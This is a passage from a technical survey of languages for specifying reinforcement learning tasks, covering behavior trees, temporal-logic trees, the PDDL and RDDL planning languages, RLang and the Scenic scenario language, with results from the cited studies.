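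The four-line reward machine for this task would stay in the state "has key" after the key fell. Its author could add a transition back to "no key", but a longer task may need many such transitions. Colledanchise and Ögren compare these transitions to the "goto" statement of early programming languages, because anyone who removes a state has to revise every transition that leads to it. In a behavior tree, control always returns to the parent node, as it does after a function call.

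Some trees use sequence nodes with memory, which don't tick a finished child again. This avoids unnecessary tests, but in the example the agent would keep walking to the door without its key.

### Learning inside the tree

Reinforcement learning can train the action in a leaf of a behavior tree or learn which branch to run. It can also train a separate policy on rewards that the tree computes.

Pereira and Engel (2015), in *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents*, put a learner inside a leaf. Their simulated firefighter goes from room to room, and a fixed tree makes it save any victim first, then put out any fire, then leave. The leaf uses Q-learning to learn which of three extinguishers works on each of three types of fire, with a reward of 10 for the right extinguisher and −10 for a wrong one. Over 30 trials, the agent ran the correct branch 100% of the time, as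 the fixed tree guarantees. Colledanchise and Ögren report that the choice of extinguisher also converged to 100% accuracy, though this was an easy problem with only nine combinations to try. When Pereira and Engel also made the agent learn which branch to run, it chose correctly 97–99% of the time, because it made some mistakes while learning.

*QL-BT* (Dey and Child, 2013) applied branch learning to a larger problem, a game in which 100 prey animals try to survive 20 predators. Q-learning first estimates the value of each action in each situation, which is described by the animal's health, its neighbors and its distance from food, refuges and predators. For each action, the method takes the situations in which the action has a positive value and uses the better half to replace the designer's hand-written conditions. It also moves the most valuable branches to the front of the tree.

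| Average over 100 runs | Hand-made tree | Q-learning without a tree | Tree with learned conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey alive at the end | 84.4 | 79.1 | 86.5 |
| Prey in a refuge at the end | 27.4 | 8.8 | 47.0 |
| Predators alive at the end | 20.0 | 0.8 | 19.0 |

With the learned conditions, many more prey went to a refuge, but the number that survived barely changed. The low refuge figure for Q-learning without a tree is misleading because those prey killed almost all the predators and so had little need for refuge.

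Learned leaves can also work against each other. If the leaf that walks to the door earns reward only for getting there quickly, its policy may drop a heavy key on the way. The tree then sends the agent back for the key, and the cycle can repeat forever. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by putting the leaves in their intended order, training a network to estimate which actions could send the agent back to an earlier leaf, and blocking those actions. The method is based on a theorem for deterministic environments: if every policy moves out of its part of the state space in bounded time and never into an earlier part, the agent completes the whole task. Rietz and colleagues report better performance than earlier methods that combine behavior trees with reinforcement learning, both in a simple two-dimensional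 world and in a detailed warehouse simulation.

### Trees that reward and restrict the agent

A tree can also guide a policy without running any actions itself. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*, train a single policy for the whole task. At each step, their masking reward behavior tree computes a reward and a mask, which is a list of the actions the policy may choose from. Every subtask has a subtree of the same shape, and a sequence node joins them:

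```
fallback
├── subtask complete?
└── sequence
    ├── near the object?
    └── interact with the object
```

The agent earns a reward when one of the two conditions becomes true and receives a penalty when it becomes false again. Until the agent is near the object, the mask allows only movement. After that, it allows actions such as turning and picking up. If the agent drops the key, it receives the penalty, and the mask again allows the actions needed to recover the key. As in Zhou and Li's sketches, a penalty at least as large as the reward keeps the agent from gaining net reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up.

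Because the subtrees are side by side, the tree keeps testing for the key after the door is open. The agent then loses reward if it drops the key, even though it no longer needs it, unless the author writes the first condition as "holding the key or door open".

In the experiments, the language model GPT-5 wrote the subtasks, conditions and masks. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, then checked the conditions against a model of the environment. For example, it searched for runs that complete the task without completing one of the subtasks. It also checked that the agent is always near an object just before completing the subtask, and that a run can finish the task without undoing any subtask.

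Z3 found a mistake in a task with a locked room. GPT-5 had defined "door opened" as "the door's state is open", but the environment hides the door's state while the agent stands in the doorway, so the subtask would have become incomplete as the agent walked through. After Z3 reported the failure, GPT-5 corrected the condition. All the final conditions passed, but the checks cover only runs of 25 steps, while an episode in the locked-room task can last 190.

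Potteiger and colleagues trained agents on three grid-world tasks and two robot-arm tasks. In one version of each task, the agent could lose its key or block with a probability of 0.05. Agents rewarded only for the whole task almost never succeeded. In the locked-room task, agents trained with the full tree succeeded at least 80% of the time, compared with 70% or less for the methods without masks. In a robot-arm task with two possible targets, agents that received each subtask's reward only once almost never succeeded, while those trained with the trees succeeded more than 60% of the time. The masks occasionally lowered success on this task, probably because they ruled out some better solutions.

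The researchers also transferred policies from a grid-world delivery task to AirSim, a realistic drone simulator. The transfer tested only navigation because AirSim has no way to pick up objects.

| Reward | Success without random drops | Success with random drops |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task only | 0% | 0% |
| Each subtask once | 5% | 57% |
| Tree without masks | 94% | 45% |
| Tree with masks | 97% | 94% |

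Oddly, rewarding each subtask once worked much better with random drops than without them, so chance differences between training runs may have a large effect on these figures.

### Temporal formulas at the leaves

In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) use a kind of tree that evaluates a recorded run instead of choosing actions. They adapt a language that Schirmer and colleagues introduced in 2024 for monitoring physical systems. Each leaf contains a formula in signal temporal logic, which gives temporal-logic formulas numerical scores that work like SPECTRL's.

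| Node | True of a stretch of the run when | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf(φ) | the formula φ is true of it | the score of φ |
| Seq(T₁, T₂) | some cut makes T₁ true of the first part and T₂ of the second | the best cut, where a cut is worth the lower of its two scores |
| Par_M(T₁, …, T_k) | at least M of the subtrees are true of it | the M-th highest score |
| Fback(T₁, …, T_k) | at least one subtree is true of some final part of it | the highest score of any subtree on any final part |
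| Kleene(n, T) | it divides into n + 1 parts, and T is true of each | the best division, where a division is worth its lowest score |

In this language, the key-and-door task is

Par₂(Seq(◇(key1 ∨ key2), Seq(◇door, ◇goal)), □off_lava).

The parallel node keeps some specifications short. "Visit S, then at least three of these five places" needs one sequence node and one parallel node. SPECTRL has no operator for doing several things in any order, so listing every order would take 60 sequences.

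Two operators can accept behavior the author didn't intend. A fallback node checks only the end of a run, so if "never touch lava" is placed under one, an agent can satisfy it by touching lava early and then staying clear. Kleene(4, ◇p) doesn't require five separate visits to p, because an agent can stand on p for five steps and have each step count as one part. To require separate visits, the author has to include leaving p in the repeated task. The number of repetitions is also fixed, so the language still can't express an endless patrol.

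### A reward and a curriculum from one tree

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's framework, TBTCL, derives the reward from the tree's scores. Let $\Phi_t$ be the whole tree's score for the run up to step $t$. The reward at that step is

$$r_t = \alpha\,(\gamma_s\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}) \;+\; \beta\sum_{g}\min(0, \rho_{g,t}) \;+\; (\gamma_s\Psi_t - \Psi_{t-1}).$$

The first term rewards the agent for raising the score. With $\gamma_s = 1$, these rewards add up to $\alpha$ times the difference between the final and initial scores.

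The second term penalizes the agent at every step it spends violating a safety formula, such as "always stay away from hazards". This penalty is needed because the score of such a formula is its worst value so far, so after one bad violation, the score stays the same whether the agent leaves the hazard or remains in it. Here $\rho_{g,t}$ is the current score of safety formula $g$.

The third term rewards progress that a parallel node's score does not reflect. Suppose an agent must reach two places, whose scores are −4 and −2. The node's score is the lower of the two, so moving towards the second place does not raise it. $\Psi_t$ is a multiple of the sum of both scores, so progress towards either place counts. Because $\Psi_t$ is zero at the end of the run, the third term helps the agent during the run without affecting which complete run earns the most.

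For deterministic environments with finitely many actions, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner proved that a policy with the highest possible return satisfies the specification, as long as some run from each starting state has a positive final score after safety penalties. In random environments, maximizing return can favor a less reliable policy that succeeds by a larger margin. For example, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time with a score of 1 and otherwise narrowly fails has a higher expected return than one that always succeeds with a score of 0.5.

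The tree also supplies a curriculum. The agent practices each leaf as a separate task and moves on when its average score or success rate over 80 episodes is high enough. It practices the children of a parallel node before the node itself, and two repetitions before three. A single policy learns all of these tasks, whereas DiRL trains a policy for each subtask. For "red, then blue", the curriculum first rewards reaching red, then rewards reaching blue by any route. The agent has to learn the order in the final phase, when it trains on the complete tree.

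The best cuts assign each stretch of a run to a leaf, and each leaf's score on its stretch shows where the agent is weak. If training stalls, TBTCL temporarily rewards only the weakest leaf that isn't a safety formula.

### Six tasks and a misleading baseline

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner tested TBTCL in a small grid world and in a continuous plane where the agent controls its acceleration. The patrol task is three rounds of "red, then blue". Each figure is the share of test episodes that satisfied the specification, averaged over 20 training runs:

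| Method | Grid: reach | Grid: red, then blue | Grid: patrol | Grid: reach and avoid | Plane: reach | Plane: reach and avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBTCL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Temporal-logic scores, no curriculum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LDBA (reward from an automaton) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| AGCL (curriculum from an automaton) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
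| "SPECTRL" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Sparse reward | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

The SPECTRL baseline's score of zero on "red, then blue" is surprising, since SPECTRL came close to 100% on a similar two-step task in its original experiments. But Krsmanović and Finkbeiner describe the baseline as using a sparse reward, whereas the original system uses numerical scores and a second layer of shaping. The baseline's results are also identical to the plain sparse reward's in five of the six columns. The comparison is therefore evidence that TBTCL beats a sparse reward on these tasks, but it doesn't establish whether TBTCL beats SPECTRL as published.

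The second row is a better comparison because that method also uses numerical scores. It did as well as TBTCL on the four tasks without obstacles, so the curriculum brought no benefit there. In the grid with obstacles, TBTCL's lead of 0.11 is only about as large as its standard error. In the plane with obstacles, TBTCL has a clear lead with a score of 0.64, and further tests indicate that it needed both the curriculum and the safety term. The agent reached 0.37 with the full reward but no curriculum, and 0 with the curriculum but no safety term.

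Other parts of the framework contributed less. The third reward term was never active in the main results, because Krsmanović and Finkbeiner turned it off for parallel nodes that contain a safety formula, and every parallel node in the six tasks contains one. Turning it on gave 0.89 and 0.70 on the two obstacle tasks, a change within the margin of error. Removing the switch to the weakest leaf also made little difference. In the plane with obstacles, 12 of the 20 trained agents had success rates below 90%, and in each of the 12 the most common weak point was the safety formula, which the switch ignores.

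The proof about the best policy assumes that the learning algorithm uses the same discount factor $\gamma_s$ as the reward. The main experiments did not meet this assumption, since they used 0.995 in the algorithm and 1 in the reward. With 0.995 in both, the success rate in the plane with obstacles fell from 0.64 to 0. The result also depended on the size of the safety penalty, so people who write specifications in this language still have to tune numbers.

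Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge that their method adds parameters and that they tested it only on a small scale. They add that finding the best cuts can require a lot of computation for long runs, and that they can't guarantee that training converges or that the curriculum's order is best.

### Repairing flawed demonstrations

*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (Puranic, Baras and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of tree to correct demonstrations before an agent learns from them. If a demonstration violates the tree, an optimizer searches for the closest trajectory of the same length that satisfies the tree and is consistent with an approximate model of the robot's motion.

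Finding the closest trajectory can be very slow because the optimizer has to select which goals the robot should reach and at which step. For continuous movement, the method fixes these choices in advance, based on where the original run came closest to success. The remaining problem is a linear program, which is fast to solve. Each repair took less than 3 seconds.

The repaired trajectories then define a potential for reward shaping, which is high near the positions they pass through and drops when the agent strays too far from all of them. The main reward comes from the tree's score. Because the potential depends only on position, Puranic and colleagues could repair trajectories with a model of one kind of vehicle and use them to train robots that steer differently.

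The experiments used 50 demonstrations for each environment. In a 10 × 10 grid, agents learned faster with the new method than with a sparse reward. In a continuous world with obstacles, a single robot reached its goal every time with either the new method or an expert's hand-designed reward, and obstacle penalties were similar. When two robots had to cover two goals, both methods again succeeded every time, but penalties were 47% lower with the new method.

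It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the repairs, because Puranic and colleagues didn't train an agent on the unrepaired demonstrations, and their method also replaced the expert's reward with the tree's score. The obstacles and goals moved in every episode, so a position that was safe in a repaired demonstration could be inside an obstacle later. The researchers suggest making the potential depend on what the robot currently observes.

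## Planning languages that define reinforcement learning tasks

Potteiger and colleagues could check their behavior trees before training because they had a logical model of the environment. Researchers in automated planning have developed languages for writing such models. The user specifies the actions, when each is possible and what it changes, along with a starting situation and a goal. Software can turn this description into an environment for a learning agent or use it to search for a plan.

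### Actions, preconditions and effects

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) dates from 1998, and planning competitions still use it. (Davidson and colleagues' language for playful goals borrows from it.) A task consists of two files. The domain file lists the predicates and the actions, with a question mark in front of each variable. In the key-and-door world, one action might be:

```
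(:action unlock
  :parameters (?k - key ?d - door ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (holding ?k) (opens ?k ?d) (agent-in ?r)
                     (beside ?d ?r) (locked ?d))
  :effect (and (not (locked ?d)) (open ?d)))
```

The problem file names the objects and gives the start and the goal:

```
(define (problem two-keys)
  (:domain key-and-door)
  (:objects key1 key2 - key  door1 - door  room1 room2 - room)
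  (:init (agent-in room1) (key-in key1 room1) (key-in key2 room1)
         (opens key1 door1) (opens key2 door1)
         (beside door1 room1) (beside door1 room2) (locked door1))
  (:goal (agent-in room2)))
```

Any fact not listed in the initial state is false, so the agent begins without a key. The goal doesn't mention keys, but a planner can work out that the agent needs one, because only `unlock` opens the door and it requires a key.

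The goal describes only the final state. To require a visit to q before p, the author has to add a fact such as `been-at-q` and make it an effect of arriving at q. (PDDL 3.0 added constraints on the whole trajectory.)

If lava is supposed to be dangerous, the model must allow the agent to step on it and must describe the harm. In a version with individual squares, giving `move` the precondition that the next square has no lava would make stepping on lava impossible, so an agent trained in that world would never learn to avoid it.

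### Chance, simultaneous actions and numbers

Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005), in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*, describe a language that they created for the 2004 competition. This language, PPDDL, adds probabilities to the effects of PDDL actions. If the lock jams one time in ten, the last line of `unlock` becomes:

```
  :effect (probabilistic 0.9 (and (not (locked ?d)) (open ?d))))
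```

In *Discrete and Continuous Planning Domain Modeling in RDDL*, Sanner (2012) found PPDDL inadequate for modeling traffic lights, where several lights change at once while cars arrive and brake at random. In PPDDL, a modeler would have to write a separate action for every combination of simultaneous actions. Six elevators that can each go up, go down or stay have 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Changes also happen only as effects of actions, so the modeler would have to write the arrival of new passengers into every action.

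Sanner's Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language (RDDL), from 2010, describes the world variable by variable. For each variable, a formula gives its next value, or the distribution of that value, based on the current state and all the actions taken at that step. In the syntax of pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description*, part of the key-and-door domain might read:

```
pvariables {
    OPENS(key, door) : { non-fluent, bool, default = false };
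    JAM              : { non-fluent, real, default = 0.1 };
    locked(door)     : { state-fluent, bool, default = true };
    holding(key)     : { state-fluent, bool, default = false };
    beside(door)     : { state-fluent, bool, default = false };
    unlock(door)     : { action-fluent, bool, default = false };
};
cpfs {
    locked'(?d) =
        if (locked(?d) ^ unlock(?d) ^ beside(?d)
            ^ (exists_{?k : key} [holding(?k) ^ OPENS(?k, ?d)]))
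        then Bernoulli(JAM)
        else locked(?d);
};
```

A non-fluent is a constant, the symbol `^` means "and", and the prime marks the value at the next step. The same formula applies to every door: if the agent tries a suitable key, a locked door stays locked with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing changes. Variables can also be real numbers with noise. For example, Sanner's Mars rover moves by the distance it chose plus a normally distributed error that tends to be larger on longer moves.

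To add an action in RDDL, an author has to revise the formula of every variable the action affects, whereas a PDDL author can add one without changing the others. Sanner acknowledges that listing effects by action is easier to write, but with that approach it is hard to decide what happens when simultaneous actions have conflicting effects.

RDDL also replaces the goal with a reward expression, which can add up terms over objects. Sanner illustrates this with a version of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbors. Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2022), in *pyRDDLGym*, write its reward as

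```
reward = sum_{?x : x-pos, ?y : y-pos} [alive(?x, ?y) - set(?x, ?y)];
```

Each living cell adds 1 to the reward at every step, and each cell the agent switches on subtracts 1. Switching on a cell that would otherwise be dead raises its chance of being alive at the next step from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds only 0.8 to the expected reward for that step. The agent should therefore do it only if the cell is likely to survive longer or help its neighbors. So whoever writes the task must again choose numbers, including a penalty for lava if the agent can step on it.

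### From planning files to training environments

*PDDLGym* (Silver and Chitnis, 2020) uses a PDDL file, which planners normally use as their model of the world, to generate and run an environment. The environment has the standard Gym interface, where the agent sends an action and receives an observation and a reward. The agent sees the current facts and the goal, but not the rules. At the start of each episode, PDDLGym picks one of the problem files at random.

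Converting a PDDL domain into a reinforcement learning environment requires deciding which action parameters the agent controls, because PDDL does not specify this. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the `move` action has four parameters: the player, the starting square, the destination and the direction. The agent needs to choose only the direction, since the other three follow from it and the current state. PDDLGym therefore lets the domain's author mark which parameters the agent controls.

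An action with three arguments has 20³ = 8,000 instances if any of 20 objects can fill each place, and 64,000 with 40 objects. Types reduce this number. If the 20 objects are ten keys, five doors and five rooms, an `unlock` action that takes one of each has 250 instances. In a Sokoban level with 50 squares, one player's `move` has 50 × 50 × 4 = 10,000 instances, but the agent chooses among only four directions. PDDLGym samples only valid actions by default, but Silver and Chitnis warn that checking validity can be slow in large problems.

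PDDLGym came with 20 domains. Many of the deterministic ones were easy for Fast-Forward, an established planner, but the hardest took it about 100 times as long as the easiest. Silver and Chitnis also had an agent act at random, learned the rules from the agent's observations, and planned with the learned rules. In some domains, including Sokoban, their method couldn't find rules that fitted the data in a reasonable time. A domain can therefore be easy to plan in but hard to learn. The 2020 version of PDDLGym supported probabilistic effects, but not numerical variables, action costs or conditional effects.

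Taitler and colleagues' pyRDDLGym does the same for RDDL and supports numbers, noise, simultaneous actions and partial observation. They added a `termination` block, because RDDL could previously end a run only after a fixed number of steps. Their 15 environments include drones, power plants and traffic. They also rewrote cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart. The usual version has the physical constants built into its Python code. In the RDDL version, a user can simulate the Moon's gravity by changing one value in the instance file. Every episode of an instance begins in the same state, so varying the start requires more instances or a language that describes distributions over worlds.

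PDDLGym turns the goal into a reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise. *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) examines when an agent that maximizes a reward made from a goal will actually reach that goal. For example, if every step carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the total penalty for never reaching the goal is only 10. An agent will therefore avoid the goal if reaching it means an immediate penalty of 15. Illanes and colleagues proved that a discounted reward of 1 at the goal prevents this problem if some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state, a condition that worlds with deadly lava don't meet.

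This reward doesn't always minimize the expected number of steps, although they also state that it does. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, and another takes 1 or 20 with equal probability. The second takes longer on average, but with a discount factor of 0.9 its expected discounted reward is 0.51, compared with 0.35 for the first.

### Plans as instructions for a learner

Because the rules are in a readable file, software can use them to help the agent learn. Illanes and colleagues combine a rough PDDL-style model with reinforcement learning. In their main example, a robot has to bring coffee and mail to an office. The model specifies that the robot must have coffee before delivering it, but doesn't include walls or positions.

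A planner finds a sequence such as "get coffee, get mail, deliver coffee, deliver mail", and the robot learns a policy for each step. The plan plays the same role as a policy sketch, but nobody has to write it. Software then removes any ordering the task doesn't require. The robot must get each item before delivering it, but it can learn from experience which to fetch first, depending on where it is.

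The robot practiced four tasks in a row and kept its subtask policies from one to the next. On the last task, with the loosened plan, it needed 70,000 training steps to find a route within about 10 moves of the shortest. A hierarchical learner with the same subtasks but no plan needed at least 1.8 million training steps to do as well. Ordinary Q-learning, which started each task from scratch, found the best policy after 3.85 million. A plan, like a partial program, can rule out the best policy, and the hierarchical learner without one ended up slightly ahead, at about 5 moves from the shortest route.

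The method did less well in a crafting game where the model was partly wrong. If the agent carried wood across a square with a tool bench, the wood turned into a plank, even if the agent still needed wood. Following a fixed plan still gave reasonable results after little training, but the loosened plan was no better than no plan.

Illanes and colleagues therefore added monitoring. The software works backward from the goal and computes the conditions under which each remaining part of the plan would still succeed. The agent then follows the shortest part whose conditions hold, so it can skip unnecessary steps and recover from setbacks. A behavior tree allows this too, but here nobody has to write the conditions by hand, because the software derives them from the preconditions and effects. Monitoring clearly improved the loosened plan in the crafting game, though the agent still didn't learn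 high-quality policies.

### Estimated distances as rewards

A planning model can also provide the potential function for reward shaping. Planners guide their search with heuristics, which estimate the number of steps to the goal by solving a simplified version of the problem. A common simplification is to ignore the facts that actions make false. The planner can compute such an estimate from any PDDL file without domain-specific advice.

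Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, use the negative of this estimate as the potential, after correcting for discounting. If $h$ is the estimated number of steps, the potential is

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{1-\gamma^{h(s)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Every step before the goal gives a reward of −1. Suppose the estimate is exact, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent is three steps from the goal. The agent's potential is −2.71, and a step in the right direction raises it to −1.9. The shaping reward for that step is −0.9 × 1.9 + 2.71 = 1, which brings the total reward to 0. If the agent is still three steps from the goal after its step, the shaping reward is only 0.27 and the total is −0.73. The agent can therefore distinguish good steps from bad ones long before it reaches the goal. In practice the estimate is inexact, and a neural network learns the correction.

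The experiments used the learned values to guide a planner's search, so they don't measure how well an agent would act without a search. The planner could examine up to 100,000 states per problem. With a heuristic called $h^{\text{add}}$, it solved the following numbers of problems, where the learned results are averages over 20 training runs:

| Domain | Test problems | Heuristic alone | Learning without heuristic | Learning with heuristic |
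|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 250 | 126 | 73 | 187 |
| Ferry | 250 | 138 | 40 | 234 |
| Parking | 700 | 607 | 1 | 619 |
| Logistics | 250 | 106 | 0 | 54 |

The network trained on problems with 2 to 6 blocks, while the test problems had 10 to 50. With 50 blocks, there are 2,500 possible facts of the form "x is on y" alone. The network could handle these larger problems because it applies the same learned weights to every pair of objects. Although learning can improve a poor estimate, it can evidently also damage a good one. Training made the results worse in logistics, where the number of problems solved with another heuristic, $h^{\text{FF}}$, also fell from 243 to 80. With $h^{\text{FF}}$ in a satellite domain, the number fell from 222 to 163.

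### Stating only part of the model

A PDDL or RDDL author has to describe the whole world, at least at some level of detail. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2023), in *RLang*, present a language for people who know only some of it. An RLang program can describe the effects of actions, rewards, goals, useful subtasks, forbidden actions or a suggested policy. For the key-and-door world, a user might write:

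```
ActionRestriction stay_off_lava:
    if (position + [0, 1]) in lava_locations:
        Restrict up

Effect main:
    if holding_key and at_door and A == toggle:
        door_open' -> 1
```

Here `A` is the agent's action. The program doesn't describe how the agent moves or where the goal is. If the learning algorithm queries something the program leaves out, RLang returns "unknown", and the agent has to learn it on its own.

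Different algorithms use this knowledge in different ways. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid with lava where every move failed a third of the time. The program described the usual effect of each move, the walls and the rewards. A planning algorithm calculated initial values for Q-learning from this description, and the agent earned high rewards much earlier than one without the program. In a moon-landing task, the agent started with a rough hand-written policy and gradually relied more on its own, which gave better results than learning from scratch. For Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the whole policy was "if you are moving left, push left, otherwise push right". It averaged a score of −119 without learning, close to the −110 that counts as solving the task.

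The RLang experiments compared agents that had advice with agents that had none. They show that the advice is useful, but the same advice written directly in Python might have helped just as much. RLang's advantage is that a user can give advice without knowing how the learning algorithm works. Like a Markov reward, though, an RLang expression can refer only to the current state, the action and the next state.

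### Why not simply plan?

If someone can write down all the rules of a world, a planner can use them directly, as DTGolog does. Training an agent by trial and error then seems wasteful, because the agent has to relearn information that was already available.

The 2023 International Planning Competition gives this objection some support. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes a track that used pyRDDLGym so that planners and reinforcement learners could compete on the same tasks. Four of the 29 registered competitors qualified. Three were teams with model-free learners, which don't use the rules, and one was a team with a planner. Only the planning team, DiSProD, completed a final submission that the organizers could evaluate. The learners therefore have no scores, and the result mainly shows that they were hard to get working under the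 competition's conditions.

Taitler and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difficulty. Some tasks had up to 40,000 possible actions per step, which makes exploration slow. The learners also lacked information about which variables affect each other. If a heater serves two separate rooms, for example, a planner's model shows that the temperature in one room doesn't affect the other, but a model-free learner doesn't have that model.

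DiSProD improves its actions by following gradients through the RDDL model. The organizers' own program, JaxPlan, does something similar, and its method explains how a planner can use gradients in a world with yes-or-no conditions. It replaces each test $a > b$ with a smooth curve,

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)/\tau}}.$$

Suppose a rover must pass the 1-meter mark. The exact test is false at both 0.90 and 0.95 meters. With $\tau = 0.1$, the smooth version rises from 0.27 to 0.38 between those positions, so the planner can calculate that moving forward helps.

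JaxPlan can use these gradients to adjust a fixed sequence of actions or to train a neural network policy. Of the 40 tasks, DiSProD won 18, JaxPlan's fixed sequences won 15 and its neural networks won 10 (the total exceeds 40, presumably because of ties). The networks won four of the five Mars rover tasks, which shows that a learned policy can beat a planner if it trains using the model.

Another track tested systems that learn from about 100 easy problems in a domain and then solve new ones with a planner. The winner, GOFAI, scored 508.5 out of 900. It learns which instances of an action are likely to be useful and ignores many of the others, which reduces the problem of the 8,000 instances. Two planners that learned nothing about the domains scored higher, at 517.6 and 574.1. Learning did help in some domains. In one about ferries, a learning system called Vanir scored 76.3, while neither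 planner scored above 64.0.

One reply to the objection is that knowing the rules doesn't make a problem easy to solve. Planning is PSPACE-complete even in the basic form of PDDL, so no known algorithm is fast on every problem. The computation spent on training a policy is also spread over many uses. The competition allowed four minutes of computation per trial, whereas a neural network can usually choose an action in milliseconds. A learner can also make the planner more effective, as Gehring and colleagues' results for blocks and ferries show.

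The objection also assumes a complete and correct model. A person may know that a robot needs a key to open a door without being able to write equations for how its fingers grip the key. In that case, planning can order the subtasks while the robot learns the movements through reinforcement learning. In *PDDLGym*, Silver and Chitnis instead hide the model's rules from the agent so that researchers can study how well it learns them.

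Recent work mostly combines the two approaches. *Learning from Less* (2025) presents a planner called Dylan that selects the plan most likely to reach the goal and rewards the agent only for carrying out the plan's steps in order. The rewards are frequent, but if the plan is to fetch key 1, the agent earns nothing for fetching key 2, even if key 2 is closer.

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner that uses experience to correct its plans. The planner gives the first intermediate goal to a learned policy, which runs until it reaches the goal or fails. The policy then returns the resulting state and a monitor's observations from the run, which the planner uses to update its model before planning again.

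## Languages that describe scenarios and families of environments

Specifying a thousand layouts of the key-and-door world in RDDL requires a thousand instances. A single scenario program instead defines a probability distribution over worlds, and software draws a new world from it for each episode.

Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues (2018) designed Scenic, a language for describing scenarios, to help train, test and debug perception systems. They tried it on software that detects cars in images. An extended paper by Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) added behaviors that unfold over time.

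### Placing the keys, the door and the lava

With a library that defines the rooms and the objects, the key-and-door world might look like this in Scenic:

```
ego  = Agent on room1
key1 = Key on room1
key2 = Key on room1
door = Door on dividing_wall
goal = Goal on room2
Lava ahead of door by Range(1, 3)
Lava on room2
Lava on room2
require (distance from key1 to key2) > 3
require (distance from door to goal) > 4
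```

`ego` is the object from whose viewpoint Scenic describes the scene, here the learning agent. `on room1` picks a uniformly random point in the first room. `ahead of` follows the door's orientation, so one lava tile always lies one to three meters beyond the door, wherever the door is in the wall. Any property the author omits takes a default from the object's class. For example, in Scenic's library for one driving simulator, a car appears by default at a random point on a road and faces the direction of traffic.

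Objects cannot overlap unless the author allows it, so the goal never lands on lava. However, this program does not guarantee a safe route to the goal, and the lava could block the way in a narrow second room.

### What a requirement costs

Scenic enforces the two `require` lines by rejection sampling. It draws a complete scene, checks every requirement, and starts again if one fails. This produces exactly the distribution defined by conditioning the probabilistic program on its requirements, but it can waste many draws.

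Suppose the author also requires the goal to be almost straight ahead of the door, and only 2% of random scenes then meet all the requirements. Scenic needs 1/0.02 = 50 draws per scene on average, and about 1% of scenes take more than 228. Another independent requirement that 2% of scenes meet would raise the average to 2,500. The author can avoid redrawing scenes to align the goal with the door by building the alignment into the placement with `Goal ahead of door by Range(5, 8)`, which always puts the goal straight ahead.

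Scenic also excludes some positions that can't meet a scenario's requirements before it starts sampling. If a car must reach an intersection within 10 seconds and can't exceed 15 meters per second, Scenic considers only starting points within 150 meters. It can find such limits because, outside behaviors, a Scenic program can't branch on random values. Fremont and colleagues report that this pruning could reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of three or more. Every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred samples per scene, which took a few seconds. That is fast enough for a test set of a thousand scenes. But at two seconds per scene, sampling for a million training episodes would take 23 days on one processor, so a user would have to spread the work over many processors.

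In Scenic, `require[0.9]` makes a requirement hold in at least 90% of scenes. Scenic enforces the requirement with probability 0.9 and otherwise ignores it. The software must make this choice once per scene and keep it while it redraws. If it chose again at every draw, a requirement that 2% of draws meet would hold in only 17% of accepted scenes, because the requirement would have been ignored in most accepted draws.

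### Worlds that change during the run

A behavior in Scenic is a function that runs alongside the simulation and chooses an object's actions at each step. This one removes key 1 while the agent is on its way there:

```
behavior StealKey(threshold):
    while (distance from self to ego) > threshold:
        wait
    take PickUpAction(key1)

Thief left of key1, with behavior StealKey(Range(2, 5))
```

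An agent that trains in this world has to learn to go to key 2 when key 1 disappears.

Behaviors can also interrupt one another. For a soccer midfielder, an author can write "hold position", interrupt it with "shoot" when the player has the ball, and interrupt both with "dribble away" when an opponent comes within five meters. Later interrupts take priority, and when one ends, the behavior it interrupted resumes.

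Scenic's requirements can also apply over the course of a run. A `require always` condition must hold at every step, and a `require eventually` condition must hold in at least one. These take more computation to enforce because Scenic has to simulate a run to check it. If 2% of 100-step runs satisfy an `eventually` requirement, Scenic simulates about 5,000 steps for each run it accepts.

Scenic requirements should restrict the environment, not the agent's behavior. If an author required the agent to stay off lava at every step, Scenic would discard every run in which the agent stepped on lava, so the agent would learn no more about the danger than it would in a PDDL model that makes such steps impossible.

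### Training soccer players

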